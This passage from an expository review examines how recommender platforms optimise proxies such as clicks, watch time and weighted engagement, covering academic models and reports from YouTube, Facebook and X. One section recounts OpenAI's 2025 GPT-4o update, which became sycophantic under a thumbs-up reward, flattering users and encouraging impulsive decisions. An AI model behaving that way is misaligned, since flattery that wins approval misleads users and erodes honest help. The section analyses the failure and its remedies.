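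Visit length alone can't show a platform whether its users benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence, including surveys. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the content is probably moreish. A platform can also insert breaks, since people who leave as soon as they are interrupted were probably staying on impulse. More click data would not help much if, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues, clicks mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions.

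Users might also try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self chooses whether to open an item and whose impulsive self determines how long she stays. Suppose a tempting video holds her for ten minutes and a useful one for four. If she opens every useful video, she must refuse more than 60% of the tempting ones for the useful ones to bring the platform more of her time. Each refusal leaves her slightly worse off now and benefits her only later, so only users who look far enough ahead succeed. A button that signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press greatly reduces the foresight they need. But Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so the model leaves out the time it would take to learn this.

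### Rare tastes that clicks barely register

Maximising engagement can fail users even if they never act on impulse. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a platform that recommends two items per visit. The user picks the better one or neither, and any pick counts as engagement. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans, averaging zero overall.

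If fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing only popular items. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy called PEAR, which starts by showing one popular and one niche item. It keeps showing both until the user's choices make her less likely to be a fan than she seemed at the start, then shows only popular items. When fans are very rare, PEAR switches after one visit in which the user doesn't pick the niche item, so about 91% of non-fans see only popular items from their second visit. Fans keep picking the niche item, so PEAR keeps offering it.

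The results depend on how much the platform cares about later visits:

| Weight of the next visit relative to this one | Engagement under PEAR | Utility under PEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform can therefore come close to the best possible engagement and utility (the benefit to users) without measuring utility. The experiment loses little engagement because there are two slots. On the mixed visit, 76% of non-fans still pick something, compared with 84% when both items are popular.

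The size of the gain comes from the model's assumption that niche items are worth more to fans when fans are rarer. If one user in a thousand is a fan, a niche item is worth 999 to that fan, so fans add about 1 to the average utility however rare they are. The whole 53% gain goes to that one user in a thousand, and everyone else loses slightly. Engagement hardly changes, because a pick counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 999.

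Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes that the platform did not know in advance. They used a simpler policy that mixes the two types for a fixed number of visits and then shows each user the type she picked more often. When fans were rare and the platform was patient, this policy also raised utility substantially with a small loss of engagement.

### Publishers who combine quality with tricks

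Both of these models leave publishers out. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let publishers choose what to make, under these rules:

- Each publisher chooses an amount of quality and an amount of tricks, such as clickbait headlines or outrage. Tricks are a cheaper way to raise engagement.
- Users like quality and dislike tricks. They refuse any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else.
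- The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would accept.
- A publisher earns 1 for being shown, minus the cost of making the item.

In the simplest version, engagement equals quality plus tricks. The user's benefit equals a baseline plus quality, minus the ratio of tricks to the user's tolerance for them.

A publisher who wants to win adds tricks first, because they take little effort. Once the tricks cancel out the user's baseline benefit, adding more would drive the user away unless the publisher also adds quality. The items with the most tricks therefore also have the most quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium (where no publisher can do better by changing only their own choices) if all users are alike and tricks take some effort. In this model, even the best items contain clickbait, so its presence doesn't show that a publisher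 is bad.

With two publishers, a baseline of 1 and a tolerance of 1, their formulas give these averages:

| Ranking | Quality consumed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Random choice serves users better here than ranking by engagement. It gives publishers no reason to invest in quality or to use tricks, so users keep the baseline of 1. When the platform ranks by engagement, competition among publishers leaves users with almost none of that baseline. Random choice is better whenever users are alike and the baseline is positive. With a baseline of zero or less, users get nothing either way. If there are two kinds of user with similar tolerances, ranking by engagement can beat random choice.

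The table also shows why costlier tricks can lower the quality people consume. A publisher won't spend more than the prize of 1. If tricks are free, publishers spend only on quality, which makes users accept more tricks. If tricks cost money, publishers spend part of their budget on them, and some compete with tricks alone. In this model, measures against clickbait, such as Facebook's and YouTube's, would lower quality by making tricks costlier. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, which would make tricks cheaper.

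That advice improves quality but does not necessarily help users. In the example, making tricks more costly for publishers raises the user's benefit from 0 to 0.08, because some items then contain fewer tricks than users would tolerate. A platform that cared about its users would therefore not want to make tricks free.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If users differ widely in how many tricks they tolerate, each publisher aims at one group and invests less in quality because there is a smaller audience to win. Ranking by quality makes publishers compete for the whole audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with $N$ sufficiently different groups where the average quality consumed is at most $1/N$ under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. When $N$ is large, total engagement is also lower under engagement ranking. An A/B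 test on existing content would miss this loss because it appears only after publishers adjust. For a fixed set of items, ranking by engagement always gets the most engagement.

The link between tricks and quality depends on users refusing items that would leave them worse off. The link is weaker for headlines that fool readers into clicking, the kind of clickbait that matters most here, because their publishers have less need to add quality. Immorlica and colleagues offer another interpretation for sites that rank by clicks, in which dissatisfied users leave the site altogether.

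Among the researchers behind the four main models in this section, only Immorlica and colleagues tested theirs on data from real users. They used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed, rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was essentially zero. Immorlica and colleagues call the correlations weak and suggest that people may rate anger on different scales. A bigger problem is that likes are themselves a form of engagement, so if anger attracts likes, the same correlation would appear without any extra quality. The data also don't test the claims about random choice or costlier tricks.

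### A bandit that drops publishers who exaggerate

A platform could try to make clickbait unprofitable. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, treat each publisher as an arm of a bandit. An arm has a fixed post-click value $\mu$, which is what a click on it is worth on average, and a click rate $s$, which the publisher sets through the headline or picture. Publishers want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on valuable items, but also wants the click rate to be in line with the value. One formula for its utility is

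$$u(s,\mu)=s\mu-\lambda(s-\mu)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a mismatch. With $\lambda=5$, the ideal click rate is $1.1\mu$.

Publishers may exaggerate even when the platform has full information. Suppose the platform always shows the item with the highest utility, and the best publisher has a value of 0.8 and the next best 0.7. The platform would prefer the best publisher to set a click rate of 0.88, which gives a utility of 0.67. But at a click rate of 1 the utility is still 0.60, and the runner-up can offer at most 0.51, so the best publisher exaggerates as much as possible and still wins every round. The platform loses 0.07 in utility each round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

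Their algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat:

1. Commit. The platform announces the rule, and the publishers then set their click rates.
2. Estimate. For each publisher, the platform tracks the average click rate over $n$ showings and the average post-click value over $m$ clicks. It puts margins of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ and $\sqrt{2\log T/m}$ around them, where $T$ is the total number of rounds.
3. Show. It shows the remaining publisher with the highest value estimate plus margin. Click rates play no part in this choice.
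4. Check. It works out the ideal click rate for every value within the margin. If the plausible range of the publisher's actual click rate lies entirely above or entirely below those ideal rates, it drops the publisher for good.
5. Fall back. If it has dropped everyone, it picks publishers at random for the remaining rounds.

Suppose a publisher's value is 0.75, so that the ideal click rate is 82.5%, and there are $T = 50{,}000$ rounds. If the measured averages match the true ones, the platform drops a publisher with a click rate of 100% after about 3,100 showings. It would not drop one with a rate of 86%, even if it showed that publisher in every round. Publishers can therefore exaggerate a little, as long as the platform cannot yet rule out that they are honest. The chance that the platform drops an honest publisher by mistake is at most about $1/T^2$.

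The threat works best on the best publishers. The platform shows them most often, which narrows their margins, and they have the most clicks to lose. In every equilibrium, a top publisher's click rate is within roughly $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$ of the ideal, where $K$ is the number of publishers. Weaker publishers can exaggerate more, but they get few showings. The platform's total regret is at most of order

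$$\sqrt{KT\log T}.$$

If the number of rounds quadruples, this bound roughly doubles, so the bound on average loss per round roughly halves. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, so this bound is close to the best possible.

In a simulation, four publishers adjusted their click rates by trial and error over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds. With an ordinary bandit, all four kept their click rates near 100% and regret stayed high. UCB-S did worse at first, because it dropped publishers and fell back on random choice. After the publishers adapted, the best one settled near the ideal rate and regret fell well below that of the ordinary bandit.

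This remedy needs a measure of the goal after every click, which many sites lack. Low click rates also make violations hard to detect. Suppose the ideal rate is Upworthy's average of about 1.5% and a publisher doubles it. With a million rounds, the platform would need more than 120,000 showings before the margin was narrow enough to detect the difference, while Upworthy's headlines averaged 3,569. Margins designed for rare events would be narrower. The model also fixes each publisher's click rate at the start, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the threat still works on publishers who change their headlines over time. The threat would also be weaker against a publisher who could return under a new name.

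Later papers have extended the idea to other settings. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) is about designing algorithms that create an incentive for honesty when the platform also uses information about each situation. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) combines elimination with bonuses so that telling the truth is each arm's best choice whatever the others do. This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium, but in that setting the arms report their own rewards and the platform has to pay them.

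### Rewards for quality and floods of new content

Platforms can also reward quality directly. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes guaranteed early showings for newcomers and a one-off payment to those who pass a set success rate. Nguyen assumes publishers can't manipulate the measured outcomes. If the measure were clicks, the payment would also reward clickbait. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) shows that entry fees can raise quality if the platform adds them to the reward pool in the right way. It assumes the platform can observe quality directly, and leaves tests on real platform data to future work.

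Platforms may deliberately make some recommendations that users would rather not get. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that earns its revenue from advertising and uses exposure to motivate publishers. It recommends some items that are worth less to the viewer than the attention they take, because the extra audience leads publishers to make better content, which attracts more attention that the platform can sell to advertisers. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform pays publishers more in cash and makes fewer unwanted recommendations. The model assumes that publishers put all their effort into quality, so it doesn't cover tricks such as clickbait.

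Tricks become a bigger problem when content is cheap to produce. *After One-Click Video* (2026) presents a toy model of a video platform that tries out new content on a limited number of viewers and promotes whatever scores well. Good videos fall to about 7% of the model's top pool if the amount of new content triples and all of the extra is mass-produced to just pass the trial. In practice, the extra content would include some good videos and many that fail the trial, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

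## What companies have reported from their own systems

YouTube, Facebook, OpenAI and X have each described what happened when they ranked or trained on a proxy. In several cases, users and publishers responded much as the models in the last section predict. Most of these accounts are company posts explaining changes already made, so the company chose what to include. The main exception is a set of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to Congress and US financial regulators in 2021. Few of the accounts compare results with a control group of users who stayed on the old system, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new reward from everything else that changed at the same time.

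### YouTube: from views to watch time to star ratings

Until 2012 YouTube suggested videos that were good at attracting views. Because a view started with a click, a misleading title or picture was often enough to get one. YouTube admitted this in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), which mentions cleavage in thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system, gives another example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on four videos that each turn out to be a fan talking about the match in a bedroom, then finds the tennis in the fifth. The search produces five views, but would have produced only one if the first video had shown the tennis.

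On 15 March 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, favouring videos that added to the time a viewer spent on the site, including time on whatever they watched next, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views immediately fell by 20% while total watch time rose, so the average view grew at least 25% longer. The number of visitors stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring because longer visits by fewer people are a sign of moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

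A system trained to raise watch time should raise it, so these figures mainly show that the training worked. YouTube took the extra time as a sign that viewers were happier, but reported no separate measure of happiness.

Covington and colleagues, YouTube engineers, gave the reason for the switch in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish, and YouTube rarely observes how satisfied anyone really is. The passages that Tubefilter (2017) quotes describe the ranking target as roughly the expected watch time per impression, which is the click rate times the average time watched after a click. Some invented numbers show what this fixes and what it doesn't:

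| | Misleading thumbnail | Two-minute answer | Twenty-minute talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Average minutes watched after a click | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Minutes watched per 100 showings | 3 | 9 | 30 |

The video with the misleading thumbnail ranks first by clicks and last by watch time. But the talk also ranks far above the short answer by watch time, even though viewers watched 90% of the answer and only 30% of the talk.

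By the time YouTube explained the change, some creators had already started making shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others were making longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work, because it was optimising for the whole viewing session. Optimising for the session partly addresses padding, since a bored viewer may leave the site, but it doesn't help with viewers who stay and regret it. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

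YouTube therefore added what it calls valued watchtime:

1. A survey asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars.
2. Only videos with four or five stars count towards valued watchtime.
3. A model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated what they watched.
4. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.

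The last step checks the model only on people who answer surveys, who may differ from those who ignore them. A YouTube employee says in Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* that millions of surveys go out every month. Responses are therefore probably scarce because too few people are willing to answer. Valued watchtime also still somewhat favours longer videos. If people watch both to the end, a twenty-minute video with four stars adds ten times as much valued watchtime as a two-minute video with five.

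In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid content on people's home pages and began to demote it. Goodrow reported that watch time over the following two and a half months was 0.5% higher than without the limits. If that comparison is sound, a system meant to maximise watch time had been recommending videos that reduced it. Perhaps the system could predict a viewer's current session but not whether they would come back the next week. YouTube doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and half a percent is a small enough difference that the method matters.

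YouTube acknowledges that surveys have a limit, since some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, it relies on human evaluators, whose judgements train classifiers that can override clicks, watch time and survey answers. After it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, US viewers spent 70% less time watching the ones it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The drop shows that demotion reduced exposure to these videos, but not whether viewers were better off.

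YouTube now tells creators that the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. An undated information sheet from YouTube lists click-through rate, view duration, likes, dislikes and surveys, so the company has kept its old proxies and added new ones.

### Facebook's attempts to filter out clickbait

Facebook at first kept clicks as a signal and tried to remove clickbait. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI* that posts with many clicks rose in the News Feed, the ranked list of posts users see when they open Facebook. As a result, headlines that revealed little about the article did well. Yet when Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

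Facebook responded by adding two signals. The first was how long people stayed away after clicking a link, since a reader who came straight back had probably not found much. The second was the ratio of likes, comments and shares to clicks. Digiday objected that the first signal might penalize publishers who deliver the news efficiently, because their readers also come back within seconds. In using the second signal, Facebook assumed that discussion was evidence of value, and this assumption caused it much more trouble later.

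Two years later, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, reported that the time-away signal had helped but publishers still relied on clickbait. Facebook was receiving thousands of complaints about it every day, according to Reuters' *Facebook's News Feed to show fewer 'clickbait' headlines* (2016). So the company began to judge headlines directly. Staff labelled tens of thousands of them by whether they withheld information a reader needed or exaggerated the story. A system then learned which phrases are common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook gave a lower rank in the feed to links from sites that consistently used those phrases.

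In 2017 Facebook extended its effort to reduce clickbait to individual posts. It built separate detectors for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, which worked better than a single detector for both. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) reports that hundreds of thousands of headlines had been labelled by then.

A publisher can't defeat a headline classifier by making a disappointing page slower to read, which gives the classifier an advantage over the time-away signal. But a publisher can reword the headline, and a plainly worded headline above an empty article would pass. None of the three posts reports how much clickbait users saw before and after the changes. Facebook's admission that the 2014 change had not been enough is probably the most credible finding, since the company had little reason to invent it.

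### Points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed what it was trying to maximise. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a less public motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in leaked documents that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff never really worked out why.

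Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff put together the first version in just over a month, as Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting more feedback. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these weights:

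| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook could then adjust the points for how close the two people were, for example multiplying them by 0.5 if the people were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

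If friends' interactions count in full, a holiday photo with 40 likes from friends scores 40 points, while a political post with two furious comments from friends scores 60. Five such comments from strangers would still outscore the photo, with 45 points. The formula measured the length of a comment but not its tone. It also gave 30 points to a reshare with enough text, although many people in the surveys had put a low value on others resharing their posts.

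The change worked by Facebook's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined as predicted. Metz quotes a later internal note that credits MSI with higher revenue and more time spent looking at the News Feed. The two accounts may use different measures of time or cover different periods.

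Evidence of the problem came from outside the metric. In the summer of 2018 Facebook repeatedly surveyed users, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that divisive posts were going viral and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same problem at other popular publishers. The following April, two researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had, by its own estimate, increased the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80% because of the algorithm.

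Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, and a party that campaigns negatively has an interest in blaming others. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Still, the complaints came from several countries and fit what the company's own analysts found. As in Immorlica and colleagues' model, an A/B test on users would miss such a change in what publishers write, because both groups see the same posts.

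Facebook's concern for the metric limited its attempts to fix the algorithm. One part of the algorithm, "downstream MSI", favoured posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook did so in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But she recorded that he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", Hagey and Horwitz report. Facebook was therefore using the proxy to judge corrections to it. Removing posts written to provoke comments will nearly always reduce comments, so this test was biased against the fixes most likely to be needed.

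Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a few posts had scores so high that they could still reach the top of the feed. Their scores were as high as a billion, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting.

The best-known repair was to Facebook's weighting of the angry emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all the new reactions, including "love" and "haha", counted as five likes, although news coverage often suggested that Facebook had singled out anger. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight in stages and planned to set it to zero around October 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

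This finding suggests that the angry reaction had been doing harm without increasing activity on Facebook. It may not show the effect of the original weight, because the weight had already fallen to 1.5 points before the final cut. The sources disagree about the intermediate cuts. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* dates a cut to four points to 2018, but Metz reports that all reactions still had equal weight in December 2019. The choice of zero also involved public relations, as an internal proposal from July 2020 mentions a discussion with the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

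Facebook replied that MSI had not been a "sea change", since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. It said it had run three tests before the launch and kept refining the formula afterwards. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Backstrom said this was because, for such sensitive topics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

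Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved towards surveys, as YouTube did. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for short videos that learns from a survey about users' true interests, and reports that it improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, the match between recommendations and users' interests rose from 48.3% to more than 70%. The gain in retention is more persuasive than this rise, because surveys supply both the training signal and the definition of a match. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, found clicks and likes insufficient for judging whether users intend to come back, so in *Retentive Relevance* they ask users directly. An intention to return is closer to retention than a click is, though people don't always do what they intend.

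### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

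In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. That signal, the main one in training, is itself only a measurement of the behaviour OpenAI wants. Meta has tried a reward similar to the thumbs ratings, based on users' heart reactions, in a live test.

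OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up case shows how an added signal can weaken an old one without anybody touching it. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal predicts approval of 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. With a weight $w$ on thumbs, the candid answer wins if

$$0.8+0.5w>0.6+0.9w,$$

that is, if $w$ is below 0.5. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still prefers candour as strongly as it did before.

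OpenAI had three sources of evidence before the launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a launch specifically tracked sycophancy.
- In a small A/B test, the users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

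Thumbs ratings were part of both the new reward and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to pass. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only one of the three checks that did not depend on user approval or a fixed set of questions.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those impressions, but decided to launch it because users' responses were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had recognized that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

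Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes much longer to measure.

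This account is unusually frank, and the quick reversal leaves little doubt that the update caused the problem. The role of the thumbs reward is less certain, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, and it reports no such comparison in its post.

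### X's published formula

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. The 2023 release included a formula that scores each post by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of different kinds of engagement.

Twitter's open-source algorithm counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to as 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A reader reporting the post counted for about −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

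Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, while for a second post both chances are 2%. Ignoring other kinds of engagement, the first post scores 0.13 and the second 0.55, so the second ranks far higher even though the reader is a tenth as likely to like it. As with Facebook's 30-point comments, a reply counts the same whether the reader is grateful or furious. The penalty for reports is the main thing that offsets this, and a 0.15% chance that the reader reports the second post would cancel its score.

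The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback, because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. It also warned that publishing the formula could help people game it. The weights are not a reliable guide to later behaviour, since platforms adjust them often and Twitter had already updated the file once before the institute wrote. CSMaP adds that outsiders could not reproduce anyone's feed, because the release left out the data and the trained models.

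PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published new code on 20 January 2026 and that its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so again every four weeks. A release on 15 May added a version of the ranking pipeline that outsiders can run. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a single large model, derived from the company's Grok chatbot, that ranks posts from accounts a user follows and from elsewhere. Its developers removed all the features that engineers had designed by hand over the years.

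X's new system changes how it predicts engagement much more than it changes what it rewards. It still adds up weighted probabilities of various kinds of engagement, with negative weights for unwelcome ones. If replies are a poor guide to what people value, predicting them more accurately won't correct that and may make the system more efficient at finding provocative posts. Outside audits, such as the one in Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, are needed to test whether this happens, because it can't be determined from the code.

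X has said more about how its creators respond, because it pays some of them a share of its revenue. Some creators solicit engagement by promising to follow everyone who replies. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that accounts caught soliciting engagement three or more times would lose their payments and might be suspended (Hutchinson 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*). He also said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in a single cycle and would credit views of edited copies to the original uploader. He gave no figures on whether such measures reduce the behaviour. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, the rule on soliciting engagement relies on the threat of exclusion.

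## Surveys and outside audits: what people click against what they value

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether people also wanted the tweets this ranking picked.

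In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users through an online panel and had them install a browser extension. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The newest-first list reflects whom each person chose to follow, so following many angry accounts can't by itself explain a difference between the lists. Participants then rated all the tweets, roughly twenty each, in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, which emotions its author expressed and which emotions it made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side.

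| Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a tweet picked by the ranking would express more anger than one from a newest-first feed about 63% of the time, or 70% for political tweets. Readers would prefer the ranked tweet 52% of the time overall, but 45% when both were political. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for what people said they wanted overall, and among political tweets it slightly favored those they said they wanted less.

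With the ranking, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms tune their rankings to bring users back.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. Because those answers produced the list, it necessarily contains more of what people said they wanted, so its other effects are more informative. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But almost all of the drop in partisan or hostile tweets came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

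A different way of breaking ties may be an easy fix. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues at first broke the ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, the list had far fewer hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. These results come from a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to see.

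Milli and colleagues' participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%). The newest-first baseline also partly depends on the ranking, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching the algorithmic feed on increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions. Switching it off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed, according to Nature Asia (2026). If the ranking had already influenced whom Milli and colleagues' participants followed, their comparison with the newest-first feed probably understates the ranking's effect.

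### X and the posts people argue with

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured values but not anger directly. News reports based on the study said in August 2026 that X feeds its users "ragebait", posts that provoke anger.

The 715 participants, all American users of X, matched the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024 they reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and installed an extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

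The study compared the results with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for the values the algorithm amplified.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
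|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues ran a second study as a check and found a similar figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply to what they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but they note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. (CSMaP's account of the same formula implies 54 times.) At 27 times, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight if all other engagement were likes. A user who replies to posts she dislikes would then see more of them and reply more.

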